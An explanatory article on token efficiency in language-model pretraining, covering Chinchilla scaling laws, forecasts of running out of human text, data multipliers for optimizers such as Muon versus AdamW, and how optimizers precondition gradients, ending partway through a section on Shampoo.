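# Token efficiency and better optimizers when training data is limited

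## Training on text, and why text may run short

Token efficiency measures how much a language model learns from each piece of its training text. A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it by having it predict up to trillions of words and adjusting it when its predictions are wrong. For years, computing power was the scarce input. But computing power now grows several-fold each year while the supply of human writing grows by a few percent, so researchers have begun looking for ways to learn more from the same text. One way is to use a better optimizer, which is the rule for changing the model after each portion of text.

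### How a model trains

A program first cuts the training text into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, about four characters of English on average. The model then predicts each token from the ones before it.

Given the text "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the next token is "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. At a probability of 0.01, the loss would be 4.6 nats. The model's loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average of these values over many tokens. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.14 for the correct token.

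The model's predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network. For each parameter, the training program calculates how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. The list of these rates of change is the gradient, which the optimizer uses to adjust each weight slightly. One such update is a step, the tokens used for it are a batch, and one full pass through the training text is an epoch.

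In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Each batch held 1.5 million tokens at first and 3 million from midway on, so the run took between about 470,000 and 930,000 steps. It covered 0.13 epochs of the available GitHub code and 0.75 epochs of the books, but went through Wikipedia 3.4 times because Wikipedia is small.

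### The Chinchilla scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

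- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. Doubling N cuts it by about 21 percent.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited number of tokens, each used once. Doubling D cuts it by about 18 percent.

To make a prediction, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Computing the gradient takes about twice as many operations. That makes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP). Hoffmann and colleagues checked this estimate against a fuller count for six models, and the two agreed to within 10 percent.

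With a fixed amount of compute, a model twice as large can train on only half as many tokens. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and it took nearly as much compute to train as Chinchilla. The formula gives Gopher a size term of 0.05, a data term of 0.25 and a loss of 1.99. It gives Chinchilla terms of 0.08 and 0.16 and a loss of 1.94, which suggests that Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla also scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0 percent, although these two were the only comparable runs at that scale.

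The split is best when a 1 percent increase in N would lower the loss as much as a 1 percent increase in D, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Because α and β are close, N and D should grow at nearly equal rates as the budget rises, N as C^0.46 and D as C^0.54. Hoffmann and colleagues also located the optimum in two more direct ways, from the training curves and from sets of runs with equal budgets, and both gave exponents of about one half. A model with twice as many parameters should therefore be trained on about twice as much text. An influential 2020 analysis by Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times as many parameters and only 1.8 times as many tokens for each tenfold increase in computation, and the large models of that period were trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

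The direct methods also produced a popular rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter. They call for about 20 billion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model and 1.5 to 1.7 trillion for a 67-billion-parameter model. The rule is rough, since the fitted formula calls for 4.1 trillion tokens for the same 67-billion-parameter model, or about 60 per parameter. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), partly rebuilt the original data and disputed the fit's confidence intervals. The constants also change with the text and the training recipe. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted the same formula to models of 14 to 600 million parameters on a different corpus and found E = 1.35, α = 0.28 and β = 0.44.

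### Why developers go past 20 tokens per parameter

The ratio of 20 is optimal only in the sense that it gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Developers also pay every time someone uses the model. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, so a model half the size costs about half as much to run. A developer who expects heavy use will choose a smaller model and train it for longer, accepting a somewhat higher loss than the same training budget could have achieved. This practice is common enough that *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tests "over-Chinchilla" training as a separate setting.

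The table shows how far this has gone by comparing four recent open models with the two DeepMind models. The AI company Magic collected the figures for the open models in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026).

| Model | Parameters active per token | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
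| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 360 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 490 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 680 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,400 |

The ratios in the last column are hard to compare because the DeepSeek models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, which would make its ratio only about 21. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to models that use every parameter for every token, so neither this ratio nor the one in the table is exactly comparable with theirs. The token counts don't depend on how parameters are counted. A large training run used 0.3 to 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022 and could use more than 30 trillion by 2026.

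A count of training tokens can include repeats. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives the total as D = U × N_E, where U is the number of unique tokens and N_E is the number of epochs. If a developer publishes only D, readers can't tell how much distinct text the model was trained on.

### How much text there is

The best-known estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024). The team, most of them at the research institute Epoch AI, started with the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages, and assumed about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. Accounting for the uncertainty in each figure, they estimated that the indexed web contains 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the nonprofit web archive behind most open training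 sets, accounts for about 130 trillion.

Much of this text is of little use for training. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use between 10 and 40 percent of it, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. They then raised the figure because a model can gain from several passes over the same text. In their summary of the revised paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They estimated that repetition multiplies the effective stock by two to five, which implies 60 to 150 trillion distinct tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 33 trillion tokens, if they were all distinct human text, would be between a fifth and a half of that.

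Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, say that web text grows by 3 percent a year, while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. The figure for web text is uncertain. Villalobos and colleagues settled on a range of 0 to 10 percent because their evidence conflicted. The number of internet users and the length of the average page each rise by 2 to 4 percent a year, but Google's index seemed to have stayed about the same size for a decade. Web archives grow faster. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Common Crawl adds 3 to 5 billion pages a month to a collection of over 300 billion, or 12 to 20 percent a year. But crawlers also collect old pages, so this rate is a poor guide to how much people write.

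A growing share of the new material is also AI-generated. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24 percent of pages contained text written or edited by AI, and that this share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. At that rate, a crawl would need roughly 10 percent more pages each year to contain the same number of AI-free pages. Earlier crawls still exist, so the human text already collected isn't lost, but the amount of human text is now growing more slowly than the web. The problem is smaller on the most widely linked sites, where the share was 11.6 percent.

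Estimates of growth in computation are firmer, and they have gone up. In *Training compute of frontier AI models*, Epoch AI recommended an estimate of 4 to 5 times a year. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020. If the best number of training tokens, D, grows roughly as the square root of computation, C, a fivefold increase in computation calls for about 2.2 times as many tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that actual datasets have grown a little faster, by 2.4 times a year.

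### When the text might run out

Villalobos and colleagues combined these trends to forecast when a single training run would use the entire effective stock. Their median is 2028, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032. The forecast assumes that past trends continue and that developers stay close to the compute-optimal ratio. If developers exceed that ratio fivefold, the date moves to 2027. Exceeding it a hundredfold would have moved the date to 2025.

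The forecast has changed since 2022, when it had high-quality text running out by 2024. Two findings changed the estimate of the stock: carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than curated collections of books and papers, and training on the same text a few times does little harm. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, still estimates the stock at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and expects that frontier runs could use all of it before 2030. It does not expect this to halt progress, because images, video and synthetic text could partly replace human writing.

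Training compute gives another way to check the date. Under the forecast, text would run out when a training run reaches about 5×10^28 FLOP. The largest known run in Epoch AI's overview of its data, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, a hundredth of that amount. If compute grew fivefold each year, training runs would reach the forecast level in just under three years. However, the leading closed developers rarely publish token counts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the stock of text they already use.

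### Two regimes

Research on training efficiency deals with two situations. In the first, computation is limited but fresh text is not, and the developer must divide a compute budget C between model size N and the number of training tokens D. The Chinchilla law belongs here, since all of the runs behind it used less than one epoch of data. In the second, computation is plentiful but text is limited, and the developer wants the lowest loss achievable on a fixed corpus with any amount of training. Qin and colleagues treat these situations as opposite extremes and place present-day training somewhere between them. Its position depends on the kind of text. In 2022, Chinchilla's training already repeated Wikipedia but left most of the code in its dataset unused.

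A good choice of model size when computation is scarce can be a poor one when text is scarce. With a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens, but a developer with plenty of computation and little text can enlarge the model without giving up any tokens. The benefit of doing so is limited. As N grows without limit, the size term in the Chinchilla formula vanishes and a loss of E + B/D^β remains. For Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, this floor is 1.85 nats, only about 0.08 below the loss that the formula gives for the actual model. Villalobos and colleagues ran a similar calculation for a fixed 300 trillion tokens and found that larger models alone brought gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in computation before the improvement leveled off.

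To get below the floor, a developer can repeat the same text, find or generate other data, or use a recipe that helps the model learn more from each token. In the formula, a better recipe would appear as a smaller B or a larger β, and Hoffmann and colleagues called for later work to raise the exponents. Researchers usually report such a gain as a data multiplier, which is how many times more tokens a reference recipe would need to reach the same loss.

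## What token efficiency means and how it is measured

Token efficiency is how low a loss a training recipe reaches with a given number of training tokens, when the model, text and batch size are fixed. The recipe includes all the other training choices, mainly the optimizer and its settings. A recipe that needs few tokens may still be slow or use a lot of computation, so researchers measure time and computation separately.

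### Origin of the term

The term "token efficiency" goes back at least to *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The report defines it in the introduction as "learning signal per token" and later as "how much performance improvement is achieved for each token consumed during training". *Kimi K2* argued that good human text was becoming scarce, which made token efficiency "a critical coefficient" in the scaling of language models.

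Moonshot tried to raise token efficiency in two ways. It trained the model with a version of Muon, a recent optimizer, instead of AdamW, the standard one. It also had a language model reword some of the best text. The rewording is meant to increase the learning signal that each token contributes, for which Moonshot's report has a separate term, token utility. A comparison of optimizers has to use the same text for each, or a gain from better text could be mistaken for a gain from the optimizer.

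Earlier work used other names for token efficiency. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024), the optimizer's software page, claimed more than 30 percent "extra sample efficiency" for less than 3 percent more running time. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (May 2025), from the company Essential AI, used "data efficiency" to mean the loss reduction a model achieves per token.

In research on how trained models answer questions, token efficiency has an unrelated meaning. It refers to solving a problem with few tokens, regardless of how much text the model was trained on. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) estimates it by dividing a model's accuracy by the average number of tokens it uses. One model in that paper matched another of similar size while using 7,000 tokens per problem instead of 14,000. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, GPT-6 Astra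 used 2.4 million tokens per task and Claude Fable 5.2 used 40 million, counting both the tokens they read and the tokens they wrote.

### The data multiplier

Loss reduction per token is awkward to use directly because it falls throughout training. In the Chinchilla formula, every doubling of the number of tokens removes the same 18 percent of the data term. Going from 1 to 2 trillion tokens therefore lowers the loss by less than going from 1 to 2 billion, although it takes a thousand times as much text. A more useful measure fixes a loss L and compares the numbers of tokens that two recipes need to reach it:

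M(L) = D_ref(L) / D_new(L)

M is the data multiplier, D_ref is the number of tokens the reference recipe needs, and D_new is the number the new recipe needs. If AdamW needs 40 billion tokens and Muon needs 20 billion, Muon's data multiplier over AdamW is 2. A value below 1 means the new recipe needs more tokens than the reference recipe.

*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI) calculates this ratio separately for each batch size. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, so a run needs fewer steps. Up to the critical batch size, doubling the batch halves the number of steps, and the total number of tokens stays the same. Beyond it, the saving in steps is smaller, and the run needs more tokens in total. That increase can differ between optimizers, so a multiplier is incomplete without the batch size at which it was measured. In tests on a model with 1 billion parameters,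 the ratio of AdamW's tokens to Muon's stayed level or rose as the batch grew.

Some papers report a percentage instead. *Spectral Allocation* (2026), which compares a modified Muon with ordinary Muon, defines a 20 percent improvement as matching ordinary Muon's final loss in 80 percent as many steps. That is a data multiplier of 1/0.8, or 1.25. Without such a definition, the "30 percent" of Jordan and colleagues is ambiguous, since it could mean 30 percent more learning per token, a multiplier of 1.3, or 30 percent fewer tokens, a multiplier of 1.43. The multiplier also depends on the reference recipe. If Muon is already a better optimizer than AdamW, a multiplier of 1.25 is harder to achieve over Muon than over AdamW.

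The comparison should also be between complete training runs. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, toward the end of a run, and the loss drops as they do. A model saved halfway through a long run therefore has a higher loss than a finished model trained on the same number of tokens. *Spectral Allocation* accounts for this by searching for the shorter training schedule that would end at the baseline's final loss, then confirming the result with a full run of that length.

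### Adding the optimizer to the scaling law

The Chinchilla formula contains no term for the optimizer. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, added two factors to it:

L = A/(ρ_N·N)^α + B/(ρ_D·D)^β + E

For AdamW, the reference optimizer, both factors equal 1. An optimizer with ρ_D = 2 and ρ_N = 1 reaches the same loss after D tokens as AdamW does after 2D, for any D, so ρ_D is the data multiplier. Multiplying D by ρ_D has the same effect as replacing B with B/ρ_D^β. With β = 0.28, a ρ_D of 2 makes B about 18 percent smaller.

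The other factor, ρ_N, does the same for model size. An optimizer with ρ_N = 1.1 would reach the loss of an AdamW model with 10 percent more parameters. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (Dwyer, 2026), a literature review, found no standard definition of parameter efficiency, but ρ_N at least measures it relative to AdamW.

When ρ_N differs from 1, the data multiplier is not exactly ρ_D. For example, if an optimizer has ρ_D = 2 and ρ_N = 0.96, the original Chinchilla constants imply that the lower ρ_N adds about 0.005 nats to the size term for a model with 1 billion parameters. With 20 billion tokens, this makes little difference because the data term is large, and AdamW would need 1.92 times as many tokens to match the new optimizer. With 1 trillion tokens, the data term is much smaller, so the same 0.005 nats cancels a larger share of the gain and the multiplier falls to 1.78.

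Volkova and colleagues fitted the law to more than 250 training runs with five optimizers. The models had 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 30 to 200 tokens per parameter. The researchers first fitted A, B, E, α and β to the AdamW runs alone. They then held those five constants fixed and fitted only ρ_N and ρ_D for each other optimizer.

They chose this procedure because separate Chinchilla fits gave unstable results. For AdamW, A was 4,966 with an error of 4,612. A larger A can compensate for a larger α, so very different pairs of values fit the same runs almost equally well. Estimates of E, the loss of a perfect predictor, ranged from 1.80 to 2.11 across the separate fits, although E should depend on the text and not on the optimizer. When the researchers used models below 1 billion parameters to predict the loss at 1.5 billion, the shared law had less than half the error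 of the separate fits.

This stability depends on the assumption that β is the same for every optimizer. If a new optimizer had a slightly higher exponent β′, its data multiplier would grow with the amount of text, in proportion to D^(β′/β − 1). Raising β from 0.28 to 0.30 would make the multiplier 64 percent larger for every thousandfold increase in tokens. The errors on β in the separate fits were between 0.03 and 0.08, too large for the fits to reveal such a difference. The shared law also fits Muon's runs less closely than a separate law does. Volkova and colleagues limit ρ_N and ρ_D to the range of models and token counts they tested.

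### A worked example

The data multiplier is often uncertain even when the losses are measured precisely. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models with AdamW and Muon. They used the same text mixture, tokenizer and batch size (about 1 million tokens) and measured the loss on held-out web text.

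| Training tokens | AdamW loss | Muon loss | Muon's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.16 billion | 2.9426 | 2.8947 | 0.0479 |
| 193.29 billion | 2.8011 | 2.7375 | 0.0636 |

To find the multiplier at 24 billion tokens, one has to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to reach 2.8947. That loss lies between AdamW's two results, so interpolation is enough. The simplest method assumes that AdamW's loss falls in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of D:

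- The larger token count is 8.00 times the smaller, and ln 8.00 = 2.079.
- AdamW's loss falls by 0.1415 over that range, which is 0.1415/2.079 = 0.0680 per unit of ln D.
- Muon's lead of 0.0479 corresponds to 0.0479/0.0680 = 0.704 units of ln D.
- The multiplier is e^0.704 = 2.02, so AdamW would need about 49 billion tokens.

A power law is more realistic because the loss cannot fall forever. Since the model size is fixed, the Chinchilla formula reduces to L = F + K/D^β, where F combines E with the size term. The calculation with β = 0.28 is:

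- An eightfold increase in D multiplies the data term by 8^(−0.28) = 0.559, which removes 44.1 percent of it.
- AdamW's data term at 24 billion tokens is therefore 0.1415/0.441 = 0.321, and F = 2.9426 − 0.321 = 2.622.
- Muon's loss of 2.8947 is 0.273 above F.
- The multiplier is (0.321/0.273)^(1/0.28) = 1.78.

The two methods agree fairly well on a multiplier of roughly 1.8 to 2, except at 193 billion tokens. There, Muon's loss of 2.7375 is lower than either AdamW result, so both methods have to extrapolate the AdamW curve past its last point. The straight line gives a multiplier of e^(0.0636/0.0680) = 2.55. In the power law, AdamW's data term is 0.179 and Muon's loss is 0.1155 above F, which gives (0.179/0.1155)^(1/0.28), or about 4.8. To match Muon's loss, AdamW would need about 490 billion tokens according to the straight line and 930 billion according to the power law.

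Small errors in the loss also change the estimate more at this end of the curve, because the curve is flatter here. If Muon's loss were off by 0.01 nats in either direction, the power-law estimate would range from 1.6 to 2.0 at 24 billion tokens and from 3.6 to 6.6 at 193 billion.

Estimating how many tokens Muon needs to match AdamW's best loss avoids the extrapolation. That loss, 2.8011, lies between Muon's two results, and interpolation suggests that Muon would reach it with 72 to 83 billion tokens. The multiplier at that loss would then be 2.3 to 2.7.

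A constant multiplier also fits these runs poorly. In the law of Volkova and colleagues, the lead of an optimizer with ρ_D above 1 shrinks as D grows, because the data term shrinks. With ρ_N = 1 and β = 0.28, Muon's lead should have fallen from 0.048 to 0.027 nats, but it rose to 0.064. Muon may have a higher exponent, or the long AdamW run may have had less suitable settings, but two token counts per optimizer are too few to tell.

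### Equal tokens and equal time

The estimate C = 6ND gives the same computation for any two recipes that train the same model on the same number of tokens. An optimizer that needs half as many tokens therefore needs about half as much computation, not counting the computation the optimizer itself uses. This is why Moonshot's researchers could treat a comparison at equal computation and model size as a test of token efficiency.

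The optimizer's own calculations can take little time. For a 1-billion-parameter model in *Spectral Allocation*, Muon's extra matrix calculations took 8.8 percent of each step's time, and one version of the modified Muon added another 7.4 percent. If that version needed 20 percent fewer steps, the run would still take 14 percent less time.

The overhead can also be large enough to reverse the result. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) compared Muon and AdamW on two very small language models using a single A100 GPU. They tried 23 settings for each optimizer, picked the best, and trained each model five times from matched starting points. Each run had 5,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, or about 20 million tokens.

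| | 17.7 million parameters | 33.6 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Muon's test loss at equal tokens | 4.8% lower | 7.0% lower |
| Muon's final validation loss at equal time | 3.6% higher | 0.7% higher |
| Muon's tokens per second relative to AdamW | 38% | 47% |

Muon won every comparison at equal data. At equal time, AdamW led on both language models, although the final difference on the larger one was within the margin of error. Muon's optimizer steps took 63 and 56 percent of the training time, against about 9 percent for AdamW. To break even, Muon would have needed a data multiplier equal to the ratio of the two speeds, about 2.7 for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger. Akhtar and colleagues also trained small image classifiers, where Muon's gains were large enough for it to win at equal time too.

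The timing result probably does not apply to large training runs. Muon's matrix calculations take the same amount of compute per step whether the batch holds 4,096 tokens or 4 million, so larger batches need less of this compute per token. Akhtar and colleagues used a basic implementation and caution against applying their time ranking to larger models or faster code. Even in their setup, repeating Muon's main matrix calculation three times per step instead of five cut training time by 22 percent on the larger language model and raised the average loss over the run by only 0.7 percent, though they tested this in only one run.

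Volkova and colleagues found a similar difference at a larger scale. They refitted their law for one family of models, using running time on eight H100 GPUs instead of tokens. Muon's factor on the data term fell from about 2.1 to 1.01. Its ρ_N rose from 0.96 to 1.22, so Muon kept some advantage, but in the model-size term.

A token count also doesn't include the work of tuning. Akhtar and colleagues calculated how well a researcher would do by trying only a few of the 23 settings. With one setting picked at random, the average loss over a run was 13.7 percent worse than the best available for Muon and 7.5 percent worse for AdamW. With five settings to choose from, the figures were 1.7 and 0.4 percent. Muon needs fewer tokens than AdamW once it has good settings, but in this experiment poor settings worsened its loss more.

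### Faster training with more text

Token superposition training saves computation by using more text. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle, 2026) changes only the first phase of training. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. In the first phase, the embeddings of several neighboring tokens are averaged, and the model receives the average as if it were one token. The model then predicts which tokens are in the next group, but not their order. After 20 to 40 percent of the steps, training switches to ordinary next-token prediction, and the finished model works like any other.

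With groups of six tokens, each step in the first phase covers six times as much text for the same computation. If that phase is 30 percent of the steps, the run uses 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 = 2.5 times as many tokens as an ordinary run with the same number of steps. Peng and colleagues used these settings for a 3-billion-parameter model. They also used groups of 16 for a mixture-of-experts model with 10 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active for each token.

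| Model | Recipe | Training tokens | GPU-hours | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 42 billion | 247 | 2.808 |
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 75 billion | 443 | 2.677 |
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 105 billion | 622 | 2.640 |
| 3 billion | Superposition | 105 billion | 247 | 2.676 |
| 10 billion (1 billion active) | Ordinary | 1.05 trillion | 12,311 | 2.252 |
| 10 billion (1 billion active) | Superposition | 2 trillion | 4,768 | 2.236 |

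At 3 billion parameters, superposition took 56 percent as long as the 75-billion-token run to reach almost exactly the same loss. But it used 105 billion tokens, so its data multiplier was 75/105, or 0.71. An ordinary run on the same 105 billion tokens reached a lower loss. The larger model took 39 percent as long as its baseline to reach nearly the same loss, but used 1.9 times as many tokens. Each of these results comes from a single run.

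Superposition is therefore more compute-efficient than ordinary training but less token-efficient. Nous Research's own summary of the work, *Efficient pretraining with token superposition*, calls the method "actively counterproductive" when text is the limit. A variant that reads ordinary tokens but still predicts groups of tokens also beat ordinary training, without using extra text. The developers consider this variant the natural candidate for training on limited text but have not yet compared it with similar methods.

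### Changes to the model

Larger models generally reach a given loss with fewer tokens, so a comparison of recipes has to state the model size. In Peng and colleagues' ordinary runs, a 600-million-parameter model reached a loss of 3.019 with 42 billion tokens, while a 270-million-parameter model reached only 3.092 with 209 billion. Both used the same optimizer, but a comparison that ignored model size would give the larger model a data multiplier of more than 5.

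Using less text can require more computation. The Chinchilla formula implies that a model with 280 billion parameters would need about 0.75 trillion tokens to reach the predicted loss of Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. That is a multiplier of 1.9, but training the larger model would take 2.1 times as much computation, and generating each token with it would take about four times as much.

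Developers sometimes reject a more token-efficient design because it requires too much computation. In tests for *Kimi K2*, Moonshot's researchers doubled the number of attention heads, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another. This lowered the loss by 0.5 to 1.2 percent at equal numbers of training tokens. They kept the smaller number of heads because doubling it would have raised the computation needed to run the full model on a 128,000-token text by 83 percent.

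Mixtures of experts make "the same model" harder to define. Moonshot's researchers fixed the number of experts active for each token and increased the total number. According to their fit, a model with 48 times as many experts as it activates reaches a loss of 1.5 with 1.69 times less computation than one with 8 times as many. If two models were matched only on active parameters, researchers could mistake this gain for an improvement in the optimizer.

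### Tokenizers and bits per byte

The amount of text in a token depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are usually harder to predict. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) leaves tokenizers out of its main estimates of progress partly because of these differences. It also cites a finding that a poor tokenizer can raise training cost by 68 percent.

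To compare models with different tokenizers, researchers can convert the loss into bits per byte of the original text:

bits per byte = L / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

A tokenizer that averages 4 bytes per token turns a text of 100 billion bytes into 25 billion tokens, and one that averages 5 bytes turns it into 20 billion. If a model with the first tokenizer has a loss of 2.0 nats per token, its loss is 0.72 bits per byte. A model that predicts the text equally well with the second tokenizer has the same loss per byte, but its loss per token is 2.5 nats. Both models learned equally well from the same text, although the second trained on 20 percent fewer tokens. Measuring the training text in bytes, as well as the loss, keeps the second model from appearing more token-efficient.

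The conversion is unnecessary when both recipes use the same tokenizer, as in Zhao and colleagues' runs. Both models must still predict the same held-out text, because a recipe may improve predictions of code, for example, more than those of ordinary prose.

### Fixed-corpus efficiency

The data multipliers above come mostly from runs that use each token once. When text is scarce and computation is not, the goal is the lowest loss that a fixed text allows. Kim and colleagues write this objective as

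L*_D = min_H L(A(D, H))

Here A is the training procedure, D is the number of distinct tokens, and H stands for every other choice, including model size, number of epochs, learning rate and weight decay (which steadily shrinks the weights toward zero). Fixed-corpus efficiency is how low this minimum is for a given corpus. It does not penalize the use of more computation or a larger model.

A data multiplier can still measure token efficiency here. Kim and colleagues take the best loss that a new recipe reaches with D distinct tokens and estimate how many distinct tokens, D′, the reference recipe would need to match it. The multiplier is D′/D. Both recipes must use their best settings, because a badly tuned reference would inflate the multiplier. Where the loss keeps falling as models grow, Kim and colleagues estimate its limit, or asymptote, from a fitted curve, so the multiplier depends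 partly on extrapolation.

Two training recipes can rank differently depending on whether we count all the tokens processed or only the distinct ones. In one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, a 300-million-parameter model with the best settings went over 200 million tokens 16 times, processing 3.2 billion in total. This run is inefficient by tokens processed, but by distinct tokens it is the most efficient among the models of that size that they trained without adding text generated by other models.

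An optimizer's token-efficiency multiplier from single-pass training may not carry over to a fixed corpus. If Muon reaches some loss after one pass and AdamW needs twice as many tokens, a developer using AdamW can make a second pass over the same text. Muon has then saved computation, but it is more efficient on a fixed corpus only if its lowest loss, after as many passes as are useful, is below AdamW's lowest.

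## How optimizers turn gradients into weight updates

Most of a language model's weights are arranged in matrices. The gradient of a weight matrix W is a matrix G of the same shape. AdamW treats each entry of G independently, while Shampoo, SOAP and Muon use the relations between G's rows and columns, which helps them reach a given loss with fewer tokens.

### Strong and weak directions

The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into separate directions:

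G = UΣVᵀ

Each direction pairs an input pattern (a column of V) with an output pattern (a column of U). The diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values, which measure how strong each direction is. Take this gradient:

G = [[5.05, 4.95], [4.95, 5.05]]

G has singular values 10 and 0.1. The strong direction, [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]], weights the two inputs equally, and the weak direction, [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]], responds to the difference between them. G is 10 times the strong direction plus 0.1 times the weak one.

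Real training has similar imbalances. Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, tracked the accumulated gradients of models with 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the largest model, each matrix they examined had one singular value much larger than the rest, often by a factor of ten or more, and most of the others were close to zero. Preconditioning means rescaling or rotating a gradient so that the model learns weak directions at a rate closer to that of strong ones.

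### Gradient descent with momentum

The simplest optimizer moves the weights against the gradient. Each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient, so most versions add momentum, a running sum in which older gradients fade:

M_t = μM_{t−1} + G_t

W_t = W_{t−1} − ηM_t

Here η is the learning rate and μ is the momentum coefficient. With μ = 0.95, a constant gradient accumulates to 20 times its size, while gradients that keep changing sign mostly cancel.

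Momentum doesn't change the relative size of updates in different directions. In the example, gradient descent moves 100 times further along the strong direction than along the weak one. Raising the learning rate to speed up progress along the weak direction would also make the updates overshoot along the strong one.

### AdamW

AdamW gives every weight its own step size. It keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square, both calculated entry by entry:

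M_t = β₁M_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)G_t

V_t = β₂V_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)G_t²

Both averages start at zero, so AdamW divides them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ to correct for the low start. With the corrected values M̂ and V̂, the update is:

W_t = (1 − ηλ)W_{t−1} − ηM̂_t/(√V̂_t + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If an entry's gradient is the same at every step, M̂/√V̂ is 1 or −1, whatever the gradient's size. If the gradient's sign keeps changing, M̂ shrinks while V̂ stays large, so the weight barely moves.

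The factor 1 − ηλ applies weight decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, it shrinks every weight by 0.01 percent per step. The "W" in AdamW refers to keeping this decay separate from the gradient. In the older Adam, developers usually added the decay to the gradient, so the division by √V̂ weakened it for weights with large gradients.

On the first step, M̂ equals G and V̂ equals G², so the update is the sign of each entry. For the example, that gives [[1, 1], [1, 1]], which is twice the strong direction and has no component in the weak one. The weak direction appeared only in the difference between 5.05 and 4.95, which taking the sign removes. Later in training, the entries have different histories, so Adam is no longer exactly a sign update. But it still rescales each entry separately, so it cannot correct an imbalance that comes from how the entries relate to one another.

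### Shampoo and SOAP

Shampoo, which Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures those relations. It accumulates two matrices of gradient statistics, one for the rows and one for the columns:

L_t = L_{t−1} + G_tG_tᵀ

R_t = R_{t−1} + G_tᵀG_t

W_t = W_{t−1} − ηL_t^(−1/4) G_t R_t^(−1/4)

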